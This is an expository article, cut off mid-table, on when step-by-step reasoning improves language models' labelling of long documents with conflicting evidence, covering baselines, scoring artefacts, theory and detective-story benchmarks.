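# Step-by-step reasoning in language models on long narratives with conflicting evidence: when it helps and where it fails

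## The task, the two ways of asking, and how the difference is measured

A large language model is a program that takes in a prompt and writes the text that follows, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. One common use is labelling documents. The prompt contains a document, a question about it and a short list of permitted answers, and the model picks one. The document may be a single contract clause, but it may also be a hospital record, a bundle of witness statements or a whole novel. In these longer documents, the relevant evidence is scattered over many pages, and some of it supports a wrong answer.

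The model can either give a direct answer, which is a label with no written reasoning before it, or write out an argument first. Its reasoning trace is whatever it writes between reading the document and answering. Providers charge for every token of a trace, so it matters whether traces make labels more accurate. They clearly do on school arithmetic. The benefit is less clear on long narratives with conflicting evidence, partly because few experiments test that combination, and partly because the difference between the two ways of answering is harder to measure than it seems.

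### A file with three notes

An invented patient file, short enough to print whole, has most of the trouble in it.

> Note 1, 3 March. Cough for five weeks, weight loss, shadow on chest X-ray. Suspect tuberculosis. Sent sputum for culture. Started tuberculosis treatment.
>
> Note 2, 28 April. Sputum culture negative for tuberculosis. Stopped treatment.
>
> Note 3, 19 May. Visit for knee pain. Diagnoses: tuberculosis.

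In a culture, a laboratory tries to grow the bacterium from what the patient coughs up, which takes weeks. The doctor who wrote note 3 was examining the patient's knee and copied the old diagnosis from an earlier page. The question for the model is whether the patient has tuberculosis at the time of the last note.

The best label is "no". But the word "tuberculosis" appears in all three notes, the newest note gives it as a flat diagnosis, and the passage that ought to decide the matter sits in the middle. A reader who counts mentions gets the file wrong, and so does one who trusts the latest entry. (A negative culture does not rule the disease out, since some patients who have it test negative. How far the result should lower the suspicion is a matter of arithmetic; "no" is the better-supported label and falls short of a certainty.)

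Three separate difficulties can make a document like this hard to label, and it pays to keep them apart.

Evidence conflicts when passages support different labels for the same document. Notes 2 and 3, for example, cannot both be right about the patient's condition in May. To settle the conflict, the reader has to consider what each doctor relied on, which was a test result in April and an old page in May.

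Superseded evidence is a statement that was true or believed when someone wrote it, but that a later passage overturns. The suspicion of tuberculosis in note 1 was reasonable in March, but the April result overturned it. To handle this kind of conflict, the reader mostly has to keep the dates straight.

A document can contain too little evidence to settle the label. Without note 2, the file would contain only a suspicion, a treatment with no recorded end, a culture with no recorded result, and a diagnosis of unknown origin. Even a careful reader could not determine the answer from these. The right response is to decline to give a label, which is called abstention. A model that must answer anyway can at least state low confidence. Calibration measures how closely stated confidence matches accuracy, so about 70% of the labels that a well-calibrated model gives with 70% confidence are right.

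A rule that helps with one kind of conflict can cause errors with another. Trusting the latest entry works fairly well for facts that change, but it fails when someone has copied an old diagnosis into a newer entry. A single accuracy figure for "hard documents" combines results from these different kinds of conflict.

### Two prompts for the same file

A direct prompt for the patient file might run:

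> Below are three notes from one patient's file. At the time of the last note, does the patient have tuberculosis? Give only the final answer, yes or no, without any working.

A step-by-step prompt keeps the notes and the question and changes the end:

> Below are three notes from one patient's file. At the time of the last note, does the patient have tuberculosis? Let's think step by step. Then write the final answer, yes or no, alone on the last line.

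Asking for written reasoning (a trace) before the label is step-by-step prompting, known in the research literature as chain-of-thought prompting. A sound trace would include three points: note 1 records a suspicion with a test pending, the test came back negative and the doctor stopped treatment, and note 3 adds no new finding. A poor trace, equally fluent, would cite the tuberculosis diagnosis listed in the most recent note and conclude "yes". The model may also answer "no" because of the words "stopped treatment", then write a justification based on the cultures. A trace is faithful if it reflects what actually determined the answer, whether or not the label is right.

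Step-by-step prompting dates from January 2022, when Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, put worked examples, typically eight, before each new question. Their direct baseline used examples that gave only answers. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the worked examples more than doubled the accuracy of the largest models, but on single-step problems they helped little or lowered accuracy. When the examples put the reasoning after the answer, accuracy was about the same as with no reasoning. In May of the same year, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, replaced the examples with the sentence "Let's think step by step". This raised one OpenAI model's accuracy on GSM8K from 10.4% to 40.7%, but brought no gain on the paper's two commonsense benchmarks.

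Developers have since trained models to reason before they answer without being asked to in the prompt, which is called built-in reasoning. Anthropic's *Thinking*, a documentation page for developers who use its Claude models, describes a model that restates the question, tries approaches, checks intermediate results and drops those that fail. Anthropic returns at most a summary of this reasoning, written by a different model, and OpenAI hides its models' reasoning text entirely. Outsiders who want to check the faithfulness of such a trace therefore have at most a summary to work from.

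For a while, users could turn built-in reasoning off, so researchers could easily compare the same model's answers to the same question with and without it. Fewer models now allow this. According to Anthropic, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2 don't allow reasoning to be disabled, though the smaller Haiku 5.5 still does at moderate effort settings. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 models don't accept the setting "none" either. Google's *Gemini が考えています* lists the same restriction for the older Gemini 3 Pro. For Gemini 3 Flash, it lists only a minimal setting, at which the model will probably skip reasoning but may not.

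### Computing a gain

Researchers usually measure the effect of reasoning by running a model twice on the same documents, once with reasoning and once for direct answers, and scoring both runs against the correct labels. The gain is the accuracy with reasoning minus the accuracy of the direct answers, in percentage points. If a model labels 148 of 200 documents correctly when it answers directly (74%) and 162 when it reasons first (81%), its gain is 7 points.

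The 7-point gain is a net figure. Reasoning may have corrected the labels on 24 files and introduced errors on 10 others, or corrected 14 and introduced no errors. The difference matters to people who have to act on the labels.

Accuracy is also a poor measure when one label is rare. If 20 patients in 1,000 have tuberculosis, a model that always answers "no" is 98% accurate but misses every case. For such tasks researchers prefer the F1 score, which is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the model's positive calls that are right) and recall (the share of actual positives it finds), calculated as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). The always-"no" model has an F1 score of zero. A model that flags 30 patients, including 15 of the 20 with tuberculosis, has a precision of 0.50, a recall of 0.75 and an F1 score of 0.60.

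This comparison assumes that the model gave its direct answers without reasoning step by step first, and that the scorer identified every answer correctly. Both assumptions are wrong often enough to change conclusions.

### When the direct answer contains reasoning

A model told to give only the answer may still write out its reasoning. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, reviewed 20 published comparisons that had a direct baseline and found that in 16 of them nothing prevented the model from doing so. In those 16, the researchers asked for the answer alone, showed examples with bare answers, or just posed the question, without restricting what the model wrote. If the model reasons in that condition, the baseline already includes part of the effect the experiment is meant to detect.

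Ariel and colleagues therefore compared two kinds of direct answer. A requested answer is what the model writes when the prompt asks for the answer alone. For a forced answer, the evaluator writes the start of the reply, here the opening of a box for the final answer, and lets the model add at most 16 tokens, so it has no room to reason first. For the patient file, the evaluator would begin the reply with something like "Tuberculosis now:" and keep the next word.

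The study tested 29 models with downloadable weights and up to 35 billion parameters on three reasoning benchmarks and later on a fourth. When the models were asked for an answer on GSM8K, 43% of replies ran past 16 tokens, with individual models ranging from none to all. The share was also 43% on MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, but 32% on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of logic and language tasks. A second language model, checked against human raters, read a sample of the replies and found an actual step toward the answer in 63% of the long ones on GSM8K, 68% on MATH-500 and 44% on BIG-Bench Hard. The other long replies mostly restated the question or padded. Among short replies, at most 1% contained such a step. Even when the prompt prohibited showing any working "under any circumstances", a third of the replies were long.

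The choice of baseline can change the measured gain a lot. Qwen4-Max, a commercial model from Alibaba, was the most accurate model on the two mathematics benchmarks. With built-in reasoning off, its step-by-step answers to 398 MATH-500 problems scored 2.7 points higher than its requested answers and 16.0 points higher than its forced answers. Both comparisons used the same step-by-step runs.

A little algebra accounts for most of the gap. Call accuracy with step-by-step prompting *C*, forced accuracy *F* and requested accuracy *R*, and let *w* be the share of requested answers that come back long. If the long ones score about as well as step-by-step answers and the short ones about as well as forced answers, then

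*R* ≈ *wC* + (1 − *w*)*F*, and so *C* − *R* ≈ (1 − *w*)(*C* − *F*).

The gain against requested answers is roughly the gain against forced answers multiplied by the share of replies in which the model did not reason. Qwen4-Max gave long replies to 79% of the problems, so the formula predicts a gain of 0.21 × 16.0, or about 3.4, close to the 2.7 that Ariel and colleagues observed. The formula assumes that long replies do as well as proper step-by-step answers, but they do somewhat worse. It still explains why models that reason unasked seem to gain little from a request to reason. Unrequested reasoning also makes rankings of models by gain unreliable. On each of the three benchmarks, about one pair of models in five swapped places when the researchers changed only the kind of direct answer.

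This seems to matter less for a yes-or-no label, such as the one on the patient file, than for mathematics. *Thinking Inertia* (Lei, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested six widely used models on yes-or-no, multiple-choice and open-ended questions and counted the replies that contained a visible step of inference before the answer. With built-in reasoning off and no further instruction, the rate was about 5% on yes-or-no questions, 46% on multiple choice and almost 100% on open-ended problems. An instruction to answer without any reasoning lowered these rates to 0.1%, 5% and 62%. Restricting the answer to a short list of labels therefore prevents much of the visible reasoning.

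A yes-or-no format does not always stop a model from reasoning visibly. When Lei and colleagues rewrote multiple-choice mathematics questions to ask whether a proposed answer was correct, one model still reasoned visibly in 37% of its replies, compared with 87% on the originals. Yes-or-no questions that take real work draw out visible reasoning, and a question about a long file with contradictory notes may well be one of them, though neither paper tested this. An easy safeguard is to check how long the "direct" replies are.

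Forcing the answer by starting the model's reply can itself lower accuracy. On the yes-or-no benchmarks, four models averaged about 84% when Lei and colleagues only told them to answer without reasoning, and about 75% when the researchers began the reply for them. The first set of replies contained almost no visible reasoning, so taking reasoning away can hardly explain the drop. Some of it may be confusion, as models given a half-written reply sometimes left the answer box empty or never closed it. Measuring the gain from reasoning against such answers overstates it. In the experiments of Ariel and colleagues, however, one model did much better on MATH-500 when they started its reply, scoring 50.7% against 36.2%. They conclude that neither baseline isolates the effect of reasoning, and advise using the one that matches how the model will run in practice.

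Evaluators can no longer choose between the two ways of asking with some of the strongest models. Anthropic's *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* tells developers that reasoning is always available to these two models, that the models control how much of it they do, and that they return an error if anyone tries to write the start of their reply. An evaluator can ask for only a label but cannot find out what the model would have answered without the hidden reasoning, so a "direct answer" from such a model can only mean a short visible reply.

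The fourth benchmark in the study by Ariel and colleagues, HotpotQA, is the closest to reading a file. It supplies ten Wikipedia passages, some irrelevant, and asks a question whose answer requires facts from more than one. The researchers used 1,000 of its questions and allowed forced answers 64 tokens, because some answers are long names. The median gains across the 29 models (28 on BIG-Bench Hard), counting correct answers in any format, were as follows.

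| Benchmark | What it asks for | Median gain against requested answers | Median gain against forced answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | grade-school mathematics | 50.6 | 59.0 |
| MATH-500 | competition mathematics | 31.0 | 43.6 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | logic and language tasks | 20.5 | 23.7 |
| HotpotQA | facts from several passages | 1.6 | 0.7 |

On the reading task, the gain from reasoning nearly disappears with either baseline. Against forced answers, the average change was −1.3 points, so some models must have lost a fair amount by reasoning. Qwen4-Max gained about 2 points against either baseline.

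This is a useful warning against assuming that results from mathematics carry over, but it shouldn't count for too much beyond that. HotpotQA is not designed to include passages that contradict each other or go out of date, its text is short compared with a case file, and the answer is typically a name to look up. The benchmark tests whether a model can find facts and combine them, but not whether it can weigh conflicting evidence, which is the part of the patient-file task that calls for a reasoning trace.

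### When the score follows the format

Scorers are usually small programs that search the model's reply for a permitted answer, and a label counts only if the program finds it. Reasoning can turn a bare "no" into three paragraphs with a "no" somewhere in them, so some measured gains and losses reflect how easily the program can find the answer rather than whether the answer is correct.

Vaddi (2026), in *Can Small Models Reason About Legal Documents?*, tested nine models on three legal benchmarks with direct and step-by-step prompts, among others. Seven were small open models, and the other two were GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, commercial models now well behind the state of the art. In one benchmark, CaseHOLD, the model reads an excerpt from a court opinion with a citation blanked out and chooses the legal holding that belongs there from five options. Step-by-step prompting lowered the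 CaseHOLD scores of seven of the nine models, by between 8.8 points (Llama-3.1-8B) and 37.2 points (Qwen2.5-7B). Of the other two, one stayed close to the level of guessing and Claude 3.5 Haiku gained 19.2 points.

The scoring rules suggest that this pattern reflects how answers were recorded, rather than reasoning ruining legal judgment in most small models and rescuing it in one. When a reply contained several valid labels, the scorer took the first, so a trace that discussed option A before settling on option D could be recorded as A. Step-by-step replies were also limited to 512 tokens, and a trace that hit the limit would stop before reaching its verdict. On CaseHOLD, under 1% of each model's replies had no readable label, so the scorer nearly always found a letter, but it may not have been the one the model settled on. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy fell from 65% to 28%, when random guessing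 gets 20%, which is about what one would expect if many of the recorded letters had little to do with the model's conclusions. Vaddi similarly hypothesizes that most of the models lose track of the multiple-choice format while they reason, whereas Haiku keeps to it.

The losses are real for anyone who runs that prompt with that scorer. But they provide almost no evidence about whether reasoning helped or hurt the models' understanding of the cases, because an answer gets a zero whether the model reasoned badly or the scorer misread its answer letter.

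The opposite distortion occurred on ContractNLI, where the model decides whether a contract clause entails a statement, contradicts it or does not mention it. Nemotron-9B gained 43.8 points from step-by-step prompting, the largest gain in the study. Its direct answers had scored about 10%, while random guessing among the three labels would score 33%. Vaddi explains that many of those answers contained no label the scorer could recognise, and that the structure of the step-by-step prompt fixed this. GPT-4o-mini, whose direct answers the scorer could already read, gained nothing on the same documents. Step-by-step prompting raised average accuracy on ContractNLI by 8.5 points across all nine models, but by only about 4 points without Nemotron-9B.

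Vaddi's third benchmark resembles a long narrative much more closely. The model reads the facts of a case before the European Court of Human Rights, about 4,500 tokens on average, and names the articles of the Convention that the state violated. Direct answers matched the full set of articles 4.9% of the time and step-by-step answers 1.1%. Both figures are so close to zero that the difference between them is weak evidence about reasoning.

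This kind of error also occurs with larger models and outside legal texts. In Kojima and colleagues' 2022 experiments, the direct score on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, was 12.7% with one phrase to draw out the final answer and 54.3% with another. Random guessing would score about 50%, so the lower figure probably reflects answers in the wrong form. The step-by-step scores hardly changed, at 54.8% and 52.3%, so reasoning raised the score by 42 points with the first phrase and lowered it by 2 with the second.

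The study by Ariel and colleagues gives a more recent example. When asked for the answer alone, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B tended to write it without the box that the prompt specified. Under strict scoring, which accepts only boxed answers, step-by-step reasoning raised the model's HotpotQA score by 42.8 points over asking for the answer alone. When the scorer also accepted correct answers outside the box, the gain was only 2.9 points, so most of the gain under strict scoring came from formatting.

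The same scoring error can occur with the patient file. A sound trace might begin, "Did the doctor suspect tuberculosis? Yes, in March", then discuss the culture and the knee, and end with "no". A scorer that takes the first valid label would record "yes" and count it as a reasoning failure. A simple fix is to ask for the label alone on the last line, read only that line, leave enough tokens for the model to reach it, and count unreadable answers separately from wrong ones.

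## Why writing out the reasoning could help, and what it cannot repair

There are four common explanations of why writing out the reasoning might improve a model's label. It may give the model more steps of computation, let it copy scattered facts close to the answer, delay its verdict until it has written out the evidence on both sides, or let it apply a labelling rule one condition at a time. Theorems support the explanation about computation, though only for idealised models. Experiments on copying have had mixed results, and the claims about delayed verdicts and labelling rules are still mostly conjecture. None of the four helps much when the model has misread the document.

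### More steps of computation

Nearly all language models are transformers, neural networks that pass each token through a fixed stack of layers. Each layer can draw on all the earlier tokens at once, so the network does a lot of work in parallel. But the number of layers limits how many operations it can do in a row, and a longer document doesn't add layers. Writing out the reasoning gets around this limit because each token the model writes is fed back into the first layer, so the next pass can start from an intermediate result.

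Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) show in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* that how much an idealised transformer gains from writing out its reasoning depends on how the number of written steps grows with the length of the input, *n*.

| Written steps | What the transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| none | only problems that a fixed number of rounds of parallel work can solve (the class TC⁰) |
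| about log *n* | slightly more at most |
| proportional to *n* | anything a finite automaton can compute |
| polynomial in *n* | exactly the problems solvable in polynomial time (the class P) |

A finite automaton is a simple machine that reads its input one symbol at a time and tracks which of a fixed number of states it is in. The proof that a network cannot simulate some automata without writing out steps assumes a standard conjecture in complexity theory, and the constructions use a slightly modified network.

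In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) proved a related result: with *T* written steps, a transformer can compute anything that a circuit of about *T* logic gates can. In their construction, each step looks up the earlier gate outputs it needs, computes the next gate, and writes the result as a token. They also trained small transformers on a task that seems to need step-by-step computation, combining a long series of rearrangements of five objects. Without written steps, accuracy mostly stayed around 20%, the same as guessing among the five objects, but with them even shallow networks did well.

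Following a case file is a little like running an automaton, since the reader keeps a current state ("suspected", "on treatment", "cleared") and updates it at each note. But most updates overwrite the old state, so a reader can find the patient's current status by looking for the last test result, without a long chain of steps. Counting whether more notes favour "yes" or "no" doesn't need a long chain either, because TC⁰ includes majority votes. (For networks that round every number to a fixed precision, Li and colleagues prove a tighter limit that rules out exact majority votes on very long inputs.) Written steps matter most when each update depends on the one before, as when a stolen ring changes hands several times and the witnesses describe only the exchanges.

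The theorems also concern what a transformer with ideal settings could compute, which may differ from what a trained model has learned to do. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) brings the argument closer to real models by calculating upper bounds on the longest computation that Google's Gemma 3 models can do without writing anything down, though a model may use much less than these bounds allow.

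Meaningless filler text before the answer gives a model extra computation without any reasoning, and it helps much less than reasoning does. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024), Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 did no better with filler than when they answered directly. Newer models can benefit a little. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* (Greenblatt, 2025), Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45% of a set of fairly easy competition problems when it had to answer immediately. Accuracy rose to 51% when the prompt counted from 1 to 300 after the problem, and 300 words of dummy Latin worked equally well. With up to 12,000 tokens of real reasoning, the model solved 90.6%. Filler therefore accounted for about 6 of the 45 points that reasoning added. This fits the theorems, since filler lets the network do more work in parallel but carries no intermediate results forward.

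### Copying scattered facts next to the answer

A typical transformer processes text from left to right, so its internal representation of each token can draw only on the text up to that point. When the model processes note 1 of the patient file, it has not yet reached the negative culture or the question. Writing out its reasoning lets the model restate the suspicion of tuberculosis after the test result, and so process it in light of that result.

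Repeating the prompt gives a model the same second chance without any reasoning. *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2025) tested this on seven commercial models told not to reason. Repetition significantly improved accuracy in 47 of 70 comparisons and never significantly lowered it. On one task built to show the effect, finding the 25th name in a list of 50, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite went from 21% to 97%. Padding the prompt with dots to the same length had no effect. When the models reasoned step by step, repetition made little difference, with 5 wins, 1 loss and 22 ties. *Replay Before You Reply* (2026) reports a similar pattern for Qwen2.5-32B, which gained 3.1 points from a repeated question when it answered directly and 0.7 under default prompts.

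These results may mean that a reasoning trace already includes the benefit of rereading. Leviathan and colleagues point out that reasoning often starts by repeating parts of the request. Models that reason may also have less room to improve.

Two studies look at scattered facts more directly. *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026) had models count records spread through a long passage. When a model answered directly, it had to spread its attention over all the records at once, whereas writing a list let it track its progress from one record to the next. *GSM* (2026) comes close to a controlled comparison. It trained two versions of one small model on the same examples for the same number of steps, one to answer directly and one to write a short trace first. The version with traces scored 100% at every length from 4,000 to 64,000 tokens. The direct-answer version made most of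 its errors on questions that required several facts.

Placing the evidence close to the answer is not enough, though. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025), lengthening the input lowered accuracy even when the model could still recite the relevant evidence, and even when the evidence came immediately before the question. The paper tested a remedy in which the model recited the evidence, then answered from a new, short prompt containing only the recited evidence and the question. An ordinary reasoning trace keeps the whole document in the input and adds to its length. *RecaLLM* (2026) describes a failure it calls "lost-in-thought", in which a long trace fills up with text that resembles the evidence and makes the real evidence harder to find. Copying evidence into the trace seems to help most when the model has to collect many items and the trace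 stays short.

### Delaying the verdict and following a rule

A model that answers directly commits to a verdict before it has written down any evidence. If it first lists the evidence for and against, it can use both lists in reaching the verdict. Wei and colleagues found early on that reasoning placed after the answer brings no gain, which is consistent with this explanation but equally consistent with the others. The model may also have settled on its verdict before writing the lists, even if it states the verdict last.

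Listing the evidence on both sides can also lead to errors. In *Task Complexity Matters*, Huang and Wang (2026) read the output of reasoning models on clearly positive film reviews and found that the models often looked for small faults, such as a weak subplot, which occasionally changed the label to "negative". The same mistake could happen with the patient file. A list of evidence for tuberculosis would have three entries (the suspicion, the start of treatment and the diagnosis in note 3), and a list against it would have two (the negative culture and the end of treatment). A model that compares the lengths of the lists gets the wrong answer.

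Finally, writing out the reasoning could help when the task has a stated labelling rule. Suppose the prompt said to answer "yes" only if a doctor had diagnosed tuberculosis and no later test or decision had overturned the diagnosis. The model could check each condition in turn in its written reasoning, and a reader could see where it went wrong.

The closest evidence comes from tasks in which the model has to work out the rule. In *The Curse of CoT*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave 16 models pairs of inputs and outputs that followed a hidden pattern and asked for the next output. Averaged over nine benchmarks, direct answers scored 5.1 points higher than step-by-step ones. On two of the benchmarks, they tested finding the rule separately from applying it, and the models were better at applying a rule they had been given. This is a reason to put the rule in the prompt rather than leave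 the model to infer it from labelled examples. But it doesn't show that a model applies a given rule better when it reasons step by step than when it answers directly.

The same experiments suggest that the answer does not always follow from the written steps. On a benchmark called MiniSCAN, step-by-step answers were right 16.7% of the time, but the models both found the rule and applied it correctly in only 5.3% of cases. Many correct answers came after a wrong account of the pattern. Accuracy also generally fell as the answer moved further from the examples, which Zheng and colleagues tested by having models recite longer and longer passages of Shakespeare's sonnets before answering.

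### The patient file in numbers

Invented numbers make it easier to see which errors a trace could correct in the patient file. Suppose the odds that such a patient has tuberculosis are 1:4 before anyone reads the notes, a probability of 20%. Suppose also that the findings in note 1 are six times as likely in a patient with the disease as in one without it, and that the negative culture in note 2 is twelve times as likely in a patient without it. Under Bayes' rule, note 1 multiplies the odds by 6 and note 2 divides them by 12. Note 3 doesn't change the odds because its diagnosis is copied from note 1. Odds of *a*:*b* correspond to a probability of *a*/(*a* + *b*).

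| How the reader handles the notes | Calculation | Odds | Probability of tuberculosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighs all three correctly | 1/4 × 6 ÷ 12 | 1:8 | 11% |
| Counts the copy as new evidence | 1/4 × 6 ÷ 12 × 6 | 3:4 | 43% |
| Misses note 2 | 1/4 × 6 | 3:2 | 60% |
| Misses note 2 and counts the copy | 1/4 × 6 × 6 | 9:1 | 90% |

A trace can prevent the double count. Once the model has written that note 3 describes a knee examination and reports no new chest finding, that text can lead it to give the copied diagnosis no weight. But if the trace omits the culture in note 2, even correct reasoning about the other two notes ends at 60%. Note 2 is still in the prompt and might influence the label anyway, but then the reasoning in the trace would not have produced the right answer.

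With these weights, preventing the double count never changes the label. A reader who has seen note 2 lowers the probability of "yes" from 43% to 11% and answers "no" either way. A reader who has missed note 2 lowers it from 90% to 60% and still answers "yes". An experiment that counted only correct labels would find no gain from the trace, even though the stated confidence would have improved a good deal.

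Whether recognising copies changes the answer depends on how many there are. If a fourth note repeated the old diagnosis again, a reader who had seen note 2 but counted both copies as separate evidence would reach odds of 9:2, or 82%, and answer "yes". Recognising both as copies in the trace would bring the probability back to 11% and correct the label. Reasoning can therefore help more in a repetitive file, provided the model has found the note that matters.

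### Six facts at 95% each

Long documents make that condition harder to meet. Suppose a label depends on six facts, and the model reads each one correctly 95% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that it reads all six correctly is 0.95⁶, or about 74%. With twelve facts, it is 54%.

Errors in a real document are unlikely to be independent, as a confusing file may cause several at once. But with six facts and a 5% error rate for each, the chance of reading them all correctly has to lie between 70% and 95%, however the errors are related. (It is lowest when the errors never coincide and highest when they always do.)

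Misread facts limit what better reasoning can achieve, whether or not the model writes it out, because a direct answer depends on the same six facts. If a model draws the right conclusion from correct facts 90% of the time, and any misread fact makes the label wrong, its overall accuracy is 0.74 × 0.90, or about 66%. Perfect reasoning would raise that to 74%. Keeping the reasoning the same but reading each fact correctly 99% of the time would raise it to about 85%.

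In practice, a misread fact does not always lead to a wrong label, and a model may catch an error when two lines of its trace contradict each other. But it may also treat a misreading as fact once it has written it down. The section on hospital records covers errors in real clinical traces.

### Do gains grow with the difficulty of the task?

If writing out the steps is what helps, reasoning should bring larger gains on tasks that need more steps. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (Mehrafarin and Konstas, 2026) provides the clearest support. It compares direct and step-by-step answers on 25 tasks with two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. In one task, an ordinary-English version of the rearrangement problem of Li and colleagues, people swap objects repeatedly and the model has to say who ends up with what. With five objects,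 the two models' direct answers were right 16% and 19% of the time, about the same as guessing, while their step-by-step answers were right 58% and 84% of the time. On recommending a film similar to four others, which takes little working out, step-by-step prompting lowered the models' accuracy by 10 and 6 points.

Causal Judgement, which asks what caused an outcome in a short story, is probably the task closest to weighing a narrative. Llama gained 6 points on it, and Qwen lost 1.

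Huang and Wang tested the idea on sentiment analysis, measuring complexity by the number of possible labels. They ran 504 configurations of models and prompts on film reviews (two labels), Amazon product reviews (five) and short social media comments (27 emotions). Reasoning lowered the F1 score by as much as 19.9 points on the two-label task and raised it by as much as 16.0 on the 27-label task.

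Those two extremes come from different kinds of comparison. The 19.9-point loss is the difference between two separately trained models, DeepSeek-R1, which reasons, and DeepSeek-V3, which does not. With the best number of worked examples in the prompt, both scored 99.3%, so R1 could evidently tell a good review from a bad one. The 16.0-point gain comes from switching built-in reasoning on and off in a single model, Magistral. That kind of comparison is the better test, and its results differ from the overall averages.

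| Dataset | Labels | Average change in F1, all comparisons | Average change in F1, same model switched on and off, no examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 2 | −4.8 | +0.5 |
| Product reviews | 5 | −3.6 | +0.5 |
| Emotions | 27 | +2.0 | +4.3 |

The last column, an average over seven models, still shows the largest gain on the 27-label task but no longer shows losses on the simpler tasks. The product-review average also combines results that range from −10.2 to +12.2. Huang and Wang did not test step-by-step prompting, so their results apply only to built-in reasoning.

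The number of labels is also a poor measure of how hard a case file is. "Does the patient have tuberculosis?" has two possible answers, yet it can take more steps than choosing among 27 emotions for one comment. Huang and Wang suggest that reasoning hurts on film reviews because classifying them requires recognising the dominant tone rather than weighing competing evidence. If they are right, the effect of reasoning on a yes-or-no question about contradictory notes should be closer to its effect on their 27-label task, though they did not test such a question.

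*TextReasoningBench* (Guo, Zhang and Qin, 2026) did include step-by-step prompting. It compared seven ways of answering, including direct answers, on five sets of short texts covering news topics, types of question, sentiment, irony and sarcasm. For the larger models, it summarises the usual benefit of step-by-step prompting, with or without a vote over several traces, as a relative gain of 1% to 3%. Single traces did less well. Averaged over the five larger models, one step-by-step trace changed F1 by between −0.4 and +1.3 points on every dataset. The scores of GPT-5.2, the strongest of these models, hardly changed except for a loss of about a point on news topics.

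The smaller models varied far more. On sarcasm, step-by-step prompting raised the F1 score of Qwen3-8B from 32 to 53 but lowered that of Llama 3.1 8B from 62 to 52. Qwen's direct answers were right only 32% of the time on a question with two possible answers, well below chance, so it probably had a strong bias toward one label. Writing out the reasoning may have weakened that bias more than it improved the model's understanding of sarcasm.

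More reasoning did not reliably improve the labels either. An ordinary reasoning trace did not improve Kimi-K2's score on irony, but a much longer one raised it by 8.5 points. Tree of thoughts, a method that explores several branches of reasoning, lowered DeepSeek-V3.2's score on news topics from 81 to 65. The most elaborate method did much worse than a direct answer, which suggests that extra computation does not fully explain why reasoning helps.

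These datasets contain tweets, questions and news items that average fewer than 40 words, so there is almost no scattered evidence for a model to gather. They are better evidence about judgement on short texts than about long narratives.

### Steering a direct answer to the right result

Mehrafarin and Konstas also provide evidence against the view that reasoning mainly adds computation. They had the model write a trace and took the hidden states of each token in it, which are the lists of numbers that the model's layers produce for that token. They inserted each hidden state at the end of the direct prompt and checked whether the model gave the correct answer. They then averaged the states that led to the correct answer and, separately, those that did not. From the two averages they calculated a direction for that question, pointing toward the successful states and away from the failed ones.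 Finally, they turned the direct prompt's own hidden state once, to point in that direction, and let the model answer.

Across the 25 tasks, this raised Llama 3.1 8B's average accuracy from 46% to 85%, compared with 69% for step-by-step prompting. The model wrote an average of 19 tokens per question, compared with 197 for the full traces. The shorter replies were more accurate, so most of the text in the full traces was apparently not needed as computation.

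The model could not have reached 85% by itself, however, because Mehrafarin and Konstas had to know the correct answer to each question and generate the full trace before they could sort the states. For a yes-or-no question, a direction built this way may do little more than push the model toward the right word. Turning the state toward the average of the failed states instead lowered accuracy to 9%, which shows how much the result depended on the sorting. When they averaged the directions over all the questions in a task, accuracy fell back to 46%, the same as for direct answers. Trying to predict the direction from the prompt alone did no better.

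Much of an ordinary trace may be unnecessary, but even when the researchers steered the model toward the answer, it still wrote out steps on problems that need several. On grade-school mathematics it wrote 39 tokens, mostly calculations, instead of the usual 179. On tasks whose answer it could read off from the question, it replied in a few tokens.

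## Detective stories: testimony against evidence

In detective stories, as in case files, statements conflict with physical evidence, clues are scattered over many pages, and the reader has to name a culprit. Unlike most case files, the stories have a known answer, so researchers can score a model's verdict against it. Two benchmarks use such stories to compare direct and step-by-step answers. In both, asking a model to think step by step barely improved its score. In one, the score improved greatly when the prompt also stated what makes a suspect guilty.

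### How to generate a murder

In *MuSR*, Sprague, Ye and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to write 250 murder mysteries of roughly 1,000 words each, along with two other kinds of story. When they asked GPT-4 for a whole mystery at once, the results were short, similar and sometimes inconsistent, so they started from the solution and worked backwards.

Each mystery has two suspects, and a program picks one at random as the murderer. The murderer gets three facts: a means (access to the weapon), a motive, and an opportunity (access to the scene). The innocent suspect gets two of these, plus a suspicious trait that has no bearing on the crime. GPT-4 then supports each fact with two smaller facts and a piece of common sense, and supports those smaller facts in the same way, forming a small tree under each original fact.

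The story includes only the facts at the tips of the branches and leaves out the common-sense knowledge. A filter also removes giveaway words such as "motive" from the lower branches, so the reader has to work out that a motive exists. GPT-4 writes one chapter about each suspect, and the program joins the chapters. Solving a typical mystery takes about ten steps of inference and nine unstated pieces of common-sense knowledge.

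### Mackenzie and Ana

In one published example, someone kills a young man named Mack at a bungee-jumping site with a nunchaku, a weapon made of two linked sticks. The suspects are his housemate Ana and Mackenzie, who lost the position of team captain to him.

| | Mackenzie | Ana |
|---|---|---|
| Means | trains with nunchaku, bought one a week earlier, and owns one that matches the forensic report | nothing in the story |
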